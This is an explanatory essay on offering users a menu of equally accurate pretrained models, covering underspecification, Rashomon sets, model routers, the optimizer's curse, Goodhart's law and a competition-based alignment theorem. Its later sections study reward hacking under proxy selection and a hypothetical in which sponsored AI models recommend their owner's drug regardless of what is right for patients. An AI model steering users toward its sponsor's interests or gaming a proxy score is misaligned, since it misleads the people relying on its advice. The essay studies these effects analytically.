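# Letting users choose among diverse pretrained models, and what this does to oversight

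## What it means to let users choose among trained models

A machine-learning model is a program that a developer fits to examples instead of writing by hand. Developers usually train many versions, keep the one with the best test score and discard the others. They can instead keep several models that score about equally well but behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and let the user pick one. The models offered to the user are called the candidate set.

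The reasons for letting users choose among models start with how training works. In pretraining, developers fit a neural network to a large, general dataset, such as the photographs of ImageNet or a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples from the task at hand, each labelled with the right answer. The resulting model can do well on new examples that resemble its training examples and much worse on others. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of pictures from camera sites that had supplied training pictures, and 41% of pictures from new sites in the same region with the same species.

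### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Beery and her co-authors also show photographs of cows that a commercial image-tagging service recognised in an Alpine pasture but missed on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar case as a thought experiment. A developer trains a network on labelled photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sand, because it had reduced its errors in training by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

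*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a case where the pattern is perfect, with every cow in the training data standing on grass and every camel on sand. Two quite different classifiers then get every training picture right, an animal classifier that uses the animal's shape and a background classifier that uses the ground. They disagree when a cow stands in a desert.

The labelled pictures don't favour either classifier, so the result depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way tend to learn simple patterns, and Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that the spurious pattern is often the simpler one. A patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow, so the developer will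 probably end up with the background classifier.

This situation, in which the training data do not determine how a model should behave on new inputs, is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from cases where the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. The paper's example of such a case is a network for diagnosing skin lesions. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions that they judged cancerous, perhaps on grounds not visible in the picture, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on those data. In the cow and camel example, a sound model with a top score does exist, but the developer may fail to get it. A menu of top-scoring models can therefore include the sound animal classifier, but it will leave out the lesion model that ignores the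 ink.

### Why test scores do not separate the candidates

Let $p$ be the source of the training data, a probability distribution over pictures and their labels. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the developer could obtain, and let $L_p(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$, its expected loss on a fresh example from $p$. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is just the error rate. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set at level $\varepsilon$ as

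$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

Take any two members $f$ and $g$. Wherever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Hence

$$\Pr_p[f(x) \ne g(x)] \le \Pr_p[f(x) \ne y] + \Pr_p[g(x) \ne y] \le 2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, any two members agree on at least 98% of inputs from $p$. Held-out data, which a developer sets aside to test the model after training, normally come from $p$ too, so testing on them barely distinguishes the members. Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 shows an animal on the wrong ground. A held-out set of 1,000 photographs then has about a 90% chance of containing no such picture, in which case both classifiers score 100%. A much larger set from the same source would reveal the difference, but only as a 0.01-percentage-point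 gap in accuracy, which few developers would act on. The bound covers only inputs from $p$, so the two classifiers can disagree about every cow in the desert.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of inputs where it does worst. It would expose the background classifier, whose accuracy is zero on its worst group, which includes cows on sand. But to compute it, someone must already have labelled pictures of cows on sand.

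Many tasks are too noisy for any model to come near zero error. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model at predicting loan defaults from credit histories, and got accuracies between 70% and 74%. For such tasks researchers work with the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of one murder. In practice nobody knows the best possible error, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) starts from a reference model $f_0$ with satisfactory performance and includes every model $f$ whose measured error is at most that of $f_0$ plus $\varepsilon$.

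Models in such a set can differ even on familiar inputs. Two models that each misjudge 27% of applicants can disagree about up to 54% of them and still have identical scores. Held-out data then show that the models differ, but the scores give no reason to prefer one. D'Amour and colleagues found equally accurate models that behaved differently under special tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predicting illness from health records.

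A developer who looks only at the score therefore gets an arbitrary member of the set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts developers' decisions by how much the developer knows about their effect. Some are intentional, some are conventional (made from habit or for lack of an alternative), and some are arbitrary, like the choice of random seed that sets a network's starting point. Which applicants get a loan may depend on that seed. Letting users choose the model replaces an arbitrary choice with a deliberate one.

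### When a score can do the choosing

Automatic selection means choosing a model by a score or a program, without a human decision in each case. In the simplest version, the developer measures every candidate's accuracy on held-out data (its validation accuracy) and keeps the most accurate one. This gives good average performance on future data from the same source.

Comparing pretrained models fairly would mean fine-tuning every one of them, which takes a lot of computation. Transferability scores are a substitute that takes much less. A program runs each model over the new dataset and uses the relationship between the features it extracts and the labels to compute a score, which is meant to predict how well the model will do after fine-tuning. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested six such scores on the usual set of eleven image models. They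 measured how well each score's ranking matched the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same order. The best score averaged 0.57, while a fixed ranking, based mostly on model size and the same for every dataset, averaged 0.91. When they removed the oversized variants, leaving models of more similar size, no score predicted the ranking reliably across datasets. Public collections also now hold tens of thousands of models, and *ModelLens* (2026) notes that running each of them over the data even once becomes infeasible.

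Language-model services often choose a model separately for each request. A router is a program that sends each request to one of several models. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in 2025. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing from cascading, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer seems inadequate. The simplest routers use only the wording of the request. Others also use each model's price, speed or speciality, or learn from users' feedback.

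Routers are mainly meant to save money, and their results are modest. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from eight categories. None did better than choosing randomly between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one did more than ten percentage points worse. In *RouteJudge*, Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) object that developers usually grade routers against fixed answers or automated scores, even though a translation or tutoring request may have several valid answers and users differ over which they prefer.

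Automatic selection is enough when a model's use resembles its training and accuracy is all that matters. Rudin and colleagues say this resemblance requires that new data come from the same distribution as the old, that the data have no faults needing repair, and that the task call for no knowledge from outside the dataset. A farmer with a fixed camera over one green pasture meets these conditions and can use either classifier. Automatic selection is not enough for a herder whose cattle cross sand, or for a lender that wants a scoring rule its staff can check by hand, since two equally accurate rules may differ in how easy they are to check.

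A program can also handle the herder's case if someone supplies labelled pictures from the desert. Teney and colleagues point out that a small validation set from the new conditions turns the problem back into ordinary model selection. Selection cannot work without any such information. They argue that good performance under arbitrary new conditions requires information beyond the training examples, and that no network design can make up for its absence. Developers also can't be sure of building in the right preference, because according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), there is no good theory yet of how to design inductive biases that guarantee the desired generalisation. The user is one possible source of the missing information.

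### Choosing in three steps

User choice works as follows. The developer generates candidates, somebody presents the differences between them, and the user chooses.

Generating different candidates takes more than retraining the same network from another random starting point. Training still favours simple patterns, so the result will probably be a second background classifier. Developers can instead use diversification, which means training several models to fit the same labelled data while predicting differently on other inputs. The method of Lee and colleagues, for instance, pushes the models to disagree on unlabelled pictures from the place where they will be used. For small models on tabular data, a more thorough option is to use a program that lists every member of the Rashomon set.

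The candidates have nearly the same accuracy, so a table of accuracies won't help users choose. The developer can instead show what each candidate answers where they disagree, such as on the cow in the desert. The developer could also show heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, so that a user could see whether the marks fall on the animal or on the sand. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar approach for a game-playing agent. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training record equally well. The proposal is to show a human overseer one picture of success under each reading and ask which is correct.

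The last step is disambiguation, which means picking one candidate using information that the training data did not contain. When two candidates differ as much as these do, a single answer can be enough to choose between them. Commercial chat products offer something cruder, a model picker, which is a menu where the user selects the model that will answer. These models usually differ in price, speed and ability, so the user is not choosing among equals.

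Choosing a model differs from several similar practices, such as choosing an output. In best-of-n sampling, which Moslem and Kelleher describe, a system produces several answers to one request and a scoring model picks the best. On the platform of Lai and colleagues, users compare two anonymous answers and learn only afterwards which models produced them. These choices settle only one answer, whereas the choice of a model affects the response to every later input, including inputs nobody has examined, so a bad choice continues to cause harm.

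Labelling examples also differs from choosing a model. A person who labels the desert photograph "cow" doesn't need to know that candidate models exist; a program compares the models' answers with the label and keeps the more accurate model. This takes little effort and is often the better method, but it requires someone who knows the right answer and a criterion that can be expressed in labels. A user who chooses a model can also consider how it reaches its answers, or whether it is simple enough to check.

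Ensembles combine the predictions of several models instead of keeping one. Teney and colleagues say explicitly that their own method, which trains a collection of models and then selects from it, has a different aim. Averaging cancels errors that the models make independently, but not an error that most of them share. For example, if five classifiers that rely on the background and one that relies on the animal vote on an image of a cow in the desert, the ensemble labels the cow a camel.

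The procedure draws on several areas of research. Work on the Rashomon set goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001, and Ganesh and colleagues found 80 papers that dealt with it in depth. The methods for making models diverse come from research on spurious features. The questions about the person who chooses come largely from studies of explanation and human oversight, in which participants were mostly doing tasks other than choosing among models. Much of the evidence therefore concerns only one step of the procedure.

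### What the choice does to oversight

Letting users choose among trained models can serve as a form of oversight because it puts a human check between training and use, and because it draws on local knowledge that the developer lacks. For example, a herder knows that their cattle cross sand, which a developer in a distant city may never have considered.

However, users can judge only what they can see. They rely on a proxy, an observable quality that stands in for what they want, such as sample answers that look right, a tidy explanation, or a heat map that highlights the animal. If the samples all come from pastures, the two classifiers look the same and the human check adds nothing. A proxy can also mislead users into choosing a model that looks better than the others but works less well.

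How people handle a model's advice gives some reason for caution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The result carries over only partly, because participants were deciding cases rather than choosing models. *Data Governance* also describes a test of oversight that does apply to choosing models, which is whether the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A user who picks from a menu plainly has influence, but it is much less certain that they understood the options, since that depends on how well the options were presented.

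Responsibility also shifts, because a developer who would have to answer for the behaviour of a single model can, after shipping six, reply that the user picked the wrong one. The EU's AI Act offers a partial guide to who is responsible. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act places most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, on the provider that develops the system. The deployer, who uses the system, must keep to its intended purpose and give it suitable data, but can take over the provider's responsibilities, for instance by substantially modifying the system. Choosing among models the provider supplied does not look like a substantial modification. If that is right, and nothing else transfers the provider's legal duties, the provider would keep them even though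 the deployer makes the decision that matters in practice.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers search deliberately for models of comparable accuracy and tell deployers which individual cases those models disagree on. Deployers would then have better information than an overall score. But a job applicant would still have no say when one model rejects them and an equally accurate one would have invited them to an interview.

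## Calculations of what a choice adds and when it does harm

A user who picks one model from a menu of $N$ supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing between two models supplies at most one bit, and choosing among 100 supplies fewer than seven. A training set of a thousand pictures labelled "cow" or "camel" can hold far more, up to a thousand bits. But one bit from the user can settle a question that all those labels leave open, such as whether the model should classify a picture by the animal or by the ground it stands on.

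A user's choice can settle a question about a model's behaviour only if the menu contains a model of each kind. A herder choosing among six classifiers that all rely on the background can supply up to 2.6 bits of information, but that choice cannot select a classifier that relies on something else. The number of candidates needed also doubles with each additional yes-or-no question. If the training data leave ten separate questions open, covering every combination of answers takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, candidates, and a menu of eight can settle at most three of the ten. Whoever generates the candidates therefore decides which questions the user gets to answer. The user may also supply less information than the menu allows, and a user who picks at random supplies none about what they need.

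### How many labels find the best candidate

If someone can label examples from the place where the model will work, a program can do the picking. Lee and colleagues calculate how many labels are enough. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best candidates under the new conditions. Someone labels $m$ randomly drawn pictures, and the program keeps the candidate with the fewest mistakes. It finds the best of $N$ candidates with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

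$$m \ge \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of a random sample strays far from the true average. The chance that one candidate's measured error rate is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no candidate is off by that much, the best one still comes first. The chance that at least one of the $N$ candidates is off by that much is at most $N$ times this bound, or $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

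With 20 candidates, a lead of 30 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, the formula requires 149 labels. Ten times as many candidates raise this only to 200, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of $N$. The size of the lead matters far more. If it is 3 points instead of 30, the requirement rises to about 14,900 labels. Telling near-tied candidates apart therefore takes many labels, though choosing the wrong one does little harm.

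These numbers are sufficient, and often far more than needed. Five yes-or-no labels have 32 possible outcomes, so in principle five could single out one candidate in 20. Choosing examples carefully gets closer to that minimum. Lee and colleagues request labels for the pictures on which the candidates disagree most. In a test with two candidates and images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, one such label was enough to find the better candidate, while random labelling worked with 32.

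### Choosing by appearance

Suppose a company is choosing a model to answer its staff's questions. It values accuracy, which we can call $q$. The candidates also differ in a hidden trait $h$, such as how readily they fill gaps in their knowledge with confident guesses. Confident answers look good in a short trial, so the company sees a proxy

$$S = q + ah,$$

where $a$ is the amount that the trait adds to a candidate's appearance. What it wants is

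$$V = q - bh,$$

where $b$ is the harm that the trait does in use. Let $q$ and $h$ be independent standard normal variables, which means that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model picked at random then has an expected value of 0.

The proxy has variance $1+a^2$. For normal variables, the expected accuracy of a candidate with score $s$ is $s/(1+a^2)$, and its expected level of the trait is $as/(1+a^2)$. Subtracting $b$ times the trait from the accuracy gives

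$$E[V \mid S=s] = \frac{1-ab}{1+a^2}\,s.$$

The company takes the candidate with the highest score. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables. The highest score is then $\sqrt{1+a^2}\,m_N$ on average, so the expected value of the chosen model is

$$E[V_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{1-ab}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}\,m_N.$$

$m_N$ has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values as 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Going from ten candidates to 100 adds about as much as going from two to ten.

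With $a = 1$, the trait improves a model's appearance as much as accuracy does. The table compares mild harm ($b = 0.5$) with severe harm ($b = 2$).

| Candidates | Score of the chosen model | True value if $b=0.5$ | True value if $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.54 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.89 | −1.77 |

The scores are the same in both cases, so a company that sees only scores cannot tell whether it is gaining or losing. The outcome depends on the product $ab$. A larger menu helps if $ab$ is below 1. Choosing does no better than a lottery if $ab$ equals 1. If $ab$ is above 1, choosing does worse than a lottery, and each additional candidate makes the expected result worse.

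The company is right about accuracy. With ten candidates, the chosen model's accuracy is 1.09 above average whatever the value of $b$. But its tendency to guess is also 1.09 above average, and with $b = 2$ the extra guessing does twice as much harm as the extra accuracy does good.

Ordinary noise in the user's judgement reduces the benefit of choosing but cannot turn it into harm. If the trait affects only appearance, then $b = 0$ and the expected value is $m_N/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, which is always positive. Harm requires a trait that both attracts the user and makes the model worse for them. A developer that wants its model chosen has a motive to increase $a$. Better presentation of the candidates can reduce it. If a longer trial lowered $a$ from 1 to 0.4, then even with $b = 2$ the expected value of choosing among ten candidates would be 0.29 instead of −1.09.

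### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Even when choosing helps, the chosen model tends to be worth less than its score. With ten candidates and $b = 0.5$, it scores 2.18 but is worth 0.54. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general form of this effect, which they called the optimizer's curse. They showed that even when every option's estimate is right on average, someone who takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate.

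Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last difference averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

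For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and for ten it is 1.54 times. It is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 times, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the 2006 paper, which had reported 0.22 because of a simulation error. Candidates with nearly equal accuracy are therefore close to the worst case. If ten candidates are equally accurate and each measured accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point, the best score overstates the true accuracy by about 1.5 points. Published scores are inflated in the same way when a company privately tests many chat models and publishes only the best result.

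Developers usually test all candidates on the same held-out data, which reduces how much the winner is overestimated. In Smith and Winkler's example, two equally good options are each as likely to get a high estimate as a low one. If the estimates are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time. If they always move together, this falls to 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average.

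Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are worth and rank the options by the result. Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the necessary probabilities. One answer is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the options as a group. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method and that a similar article did so a year later.

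For the company choosing a model, the correction multiplies every score by $(1-ab)/(1+a^2)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, this factor is one quarter, so the company expects less but still picks the same model. With $b = 2$, the factor is minus one half, so the company should pick the model with the lowest score. The company cannot tell which case applies without knowing $b$, and the scores contain no information about $b$.

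Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are both normal and may depend on each other, as they do here. Among candidates with higher and higher scores, the correlation between score and goal falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of the law. In terms of $a$ and $b$, the goal's rate of increase in their result is the same factor $(1-ab)/(1+a^2)$. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out every case where $ab$ exceeds 1. This is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out $a = 1$ with $b = 0.5$, where the goal still rises.

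The optimizer's curse also has a limit set by information. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the average error in a selected estimate is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I},$$

where $\sigma$ describes the spread of each estimate and $I$ is the information that the choice contains about the errors in the estimates. With natural logarithms, $I$ cannot exceed $\ln N$. For ten options the bound is 2.15 standard deviations, compared with a true figure of 1.54. A choice made before seeing the estimates has $I = 0$ and suffers no bias. A larger menu lets the user supply more information, but it also leaves more room for error.

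There is a similar ceiling on what a chooser can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider independent, normally distributed options and a chooser who learns about them from $M$ pairwise comparisons. The gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ measures how far the selection departs from a blind pick, and is at most $\ln N$ when the blind pick gives $N$ candidates equal chances. The factor $p$ is the share of options that are relevant to the task. A small case shows the role of $M$. Ten comparisons involve at most 20 models, so on a menu of 100, at least 80 add nothing. A company that offers a long menu and a brief trial therefore gives users less choice than it appears to. In experiments on answers from language models, the law fitted the measured gains closely, with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%.

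### When the bell curves do not hold

In the formula for the chosen model's value, the sign depends on $ab$ and is the same for every menu size. Real proxies can behave differently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, programs trained to predict the answers people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of true human judgement and trained smaller ones on its outputs to serve as proxies. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of answers grew, the true score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise would have produced a steady rise, so they concluded that the noise had some other shape or that another mechanism was involved.

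Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including taking the top score of $n$, true quality changes direction at most once: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. The bell-curve model allows only steady improvement or steady decline.

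Even a rare defect can make the average value of the user's chosen model rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the user judges sound candidates perfectly, but 5% of candidates have a defect that makes them look better than any sound one and lowers their value by 4. A model taken without any choice has an average value of −0.20. The average is 0.16 for the best-looking of three candidates and −0.63 for the best-looking of ten. With three candidates, the benefit of comparing sound models outweighs the risk of meeting a defective one, but a set of ten contains a defective candidate 40% of the time, and the user always picks a defective candidate when there is one.

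The effect of selection also depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that the error in the proxy is independent of true value. If extreme errors are very rare, as with a bell curve, stricter selection raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are much more common than huge true values, extreme scores come almost entirely from error, and stricter selection eventually gains nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where selection can do harm, in which the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a setting in which the harm has no limit.

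These results describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, and picking one model out of ten is not very strict. Kwa and colleagues also had a reward model score text written by a language model, and found that the scores roughly followed a bell curve. That is mildly reassuring for automated scores, but we can't infer from it how human impressions are distributed.

Candidates are rarely independent, because developers often fine-tune them from the same base model. If every pair of candidates has correlation $\rho$ in both accuracy and the hidden trait, the gain or loss from choosing is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Offering near-copies therefore reduces the harm from choosing when $ab$ exceeds 1 and reduces the benefit otherwise.

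### The burden on testing

A developer can test candidates before offering them. Suppose 5% of candidates are harmful, and the tests miss a fifth of those but never reject a sound model. Each candidate then has a 1% chance of being harmful and passing. The chance that a batch of 20 includes at least one undetected harmful model is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

The risk to the user depends on how they choose. If they pick at random among the models that passed, the risk is $0.01/0.96$, or about 1%, and the size of the menu makes no difference. If the harmful models are also the most attractive, a user who always prefers them gets one 18% of the time, or 63% of the time with 100 candidates. Most users would fall between these extremes, though one who can recognise harmful models would face a risk below 1%.

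To bring the worst case for 20 candidates down to 1%, the tests could miss only about one harmful model in 100, instead of one in five. Testers would need to run the tests on about 300 models known to be harmful, and catch every one, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Few developers are likely to have that many.

False alarms raise the worst case somewhat, because harmful models then make up a larger share of the models that pass. If the tests also reject a tenth of the sound models, and the developer adds new candidates until 20 have passed, the worst case is 21%, compared with 19% without false alarms. If the tests reject half of the sound models, it is 34%.

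In the extreme case of shared origins, all 20 candidates have the same defect or none do, and the tests catch all of the defective models or none. The chance of an undetected harmful model is then only 1%, but whenever it happens the user has no sound model to choose.

Screening and a shorter menu both limit the damage, so these figures don't count against user choice itself. Without tests, a batch of 20 would include a harmful model 64% of the time, so even tests that miss a fifth of harmful models greatly reduce the worst-case risk. Offering three tested candidates instead of 20 cuts the remaining risk by more than four fifths, to 3%. In the bell-curve model, a menu of three still provides 45% of the gain available from 20.

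Screening can also target the hidden trait directly. Suppose the company with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ screens out the most extreme guessers, which halves the trait's standard deviation among the remaining candidates but leaves its average the same and its distribution roughly normal. Choosing among ten then gains 0.69 instead of losing 1.09, because accuracy now accounts for most of the differences in appearance.

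Another option is to not always take the highest score. Russo and Zou show that picking at random among the few highest estimates lowers the bound on the error. Khalaf and colleagues use a tunable rule that favours high scores. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, the tuned rule gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score, starting from about 50 candidates. When higher proxy scores always meant lower true quality, the best setting was a random pick. Tuning requires a sample of cases in which true quality is known, which a user who chooses by appearance usually lacks.

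## Proofs about what a varied menu guarantees the chooser

The calculations so far assumed a fixed set of candidate models. In a market, developers decide what to release knowing that users will compare it with the alternatives. This can help users even when every developer's goals differ from theirs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user who evaluates every model accurately, and then uses only the best, can do almost as well as with a developer who fully shares the user's goals. The proof relies on demanding conditions that a menu of pretrained models will often fail to meet. Other proofs concern how few models a menu needs for every user to find a nearly ideal one.

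### A doctor and two drug makers

The main example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatments. Each model is owned or sponsored by a drug maker that wants patients to get better treatment, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

Suppose exactly one of two drugs, A and B, is right for each patient. Drug A is right for 60% of patients, but the doctor cannot tell which ones without a model. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. Each developer values the result as the doctor does, but gains an extra 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. Developer A therefore prefers a wrong prescription of A (0.8) to a right prescription of B (0.6), and developer B likewise prefers a wrong prescription of B to a right prescription of A. Both developers' goals are therefore far from the doctor's.

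But every prescription gives the bonus to exactly one developer, so the average of the two developers' values is always the doctor's value plus 0.2, and the biases cancel out.

The general condition works the same way. Let $a$ be the user's action and $y$ the state of the world, such as which drug is right. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the result is, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the utility of developer $i$. The condition holds with error $\varepsilon$ if there are weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

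$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The set of all weighted averages of some functions is their convex hull, so this is called the convex-hull condition. In the doctor's case, both weights are one half, $c$ is −0.2, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The weights appear only in the proof, and nobody has to know them.

### Why competition helps the user

Collina and colleagues call their simplest setting the best-AI selection game. Each developer first commits to a conversation rule, for example by releasing a trained model. The rule determines how the model replies, given the model's information and the conversation so far. The user then works out the expected utility of using each model alone, picks the model with the highest, talks only to that model, and acts. The action affects every developer, including those whose models the user rejected. For example, a drug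 maker profits from a prescription for its drug whichever model recommended it.

A set of models is in equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own model. Let $U^*$ be the most that a developer with exactly the user's goals could provide. The theorem says that in every equilibrium the user's expected utility is at least

$$U^* - 2\varepsilon.$$

If developer A is alone in the market, the doctor has no such protection. Developer A can release a model that recommends drug A for everyone. The doctor follows it, since drug A is the better guess anyway, and gets 0.52 on average. An honest model would give the doctor 0.60, but developer A would get 0.84 instead of 0.92.

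Now developer B enters. While the doctor prescribes A to everyone, B gets 0.52. If B releases an honest model, the doctor switches to it and B gets 0.76. So recommending A to everyone cannot be a stable outcome in this market.

The general proof extends this reasoning by supposing that the user gets less than $U^* - 2\varepsilon$. Any developer could then win the user by switching to the model that a fully aligned developer would release. In equilibrium no developer wants to, so each developer's utility is at least as high under the present outcome as it would be after the switch, and the same holds for every weighted average of their utilities. One of those averages matches the user's utility to within $\varepsilon$, so the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by staying with the present outcome, which contradicts the assumption. In the doctor's case, the developers' utilities add up to 1.60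 under honest advice and 1.44 when everyone gets drug A, so at least one developer must gain from honest advice.

The proof requires the developers to have different interests, but both may end up offering the same honest model.

The paper also covers users who consult every model before each decision. The guarantee for these users needs a further assumption, for instance that a fully aligned model could lead the user to the best possible action. This assumption isn't needed when the user sticks to one model, because the result then depends only on that model.

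### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of imperfect models come closer to a user's values than any single model does. They told GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset by gut feeling, as an ordinary person would, and used its scores as the user's utility. They then had another model reword the instruction 100 times, and the 100 sets of scores that resulted stood in for the developers. A second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with the average human rating as the user's utility.

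The best weighted average had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single set of scores on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. A simple average did much worse than the weighted one, and on MovieLens it also did worse than the best single set. The results were similar when the researchers started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, instead of one instruction.

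The researchers also used OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew opinion surveys of Americans. Individual respondents stood in for the users, and nine language models stood in for the developers. On four survey topics, with 50 respondents each, the best combination of models with non-negative weights fitted their answers better than the best single model. The error generally fell as they added models.

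These results make the condition more plausible but do not establish it. The fits measure average error, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all actions and states. In the ETHICS test, the same language model played the user and the developers, so a bias common to all its scores would not have shown up.

Finally, they computed equilibria for small games with up to six developers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user never did worse than the theorem's bound, and sometimes did no better. Adding a second developer produced a significant gain in most of the games. These simulations check the mathematics, since the simulated users and developers behave as the theorem assumes.

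### When the guarantee fails

Competition cannot remove a bias that all developers share. Suppose the doctor is choosing between a drug and no drug, 60% of patients need the drug, and each developer gains 0.4 from any prescription. The other numbers stay the same. Recommending the drug to everyone gives the doctor 0.52 and each developer 0.92, while honest advice gives the doctor 0.60 and each developer 0.84. Neither developer wants to be the first to release an honest model, so both can go on recommending the drug to everyone. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is now 0.2, and the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.20, less than the value of treating every patient wrongly. A good equilibrium still exists, because neither developer can mislead the doctor by changing its own model while the other's is honest, but nothing pushes the market towards it.

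Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar weakness in a model of prices, which restrain misbehaving AI agents less when everyone bears the loss.

Biases would also cancel if every developer aimed at the user's goals and missed at random. Collina and colleagues calculate how many developers are enough for a simple average to come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's utility. With ten possible actions, ten states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives 415 developers. A well-chosen weighted average could get as close with fewer, but the calculation also assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they train on much the same data and copy each other's methods.

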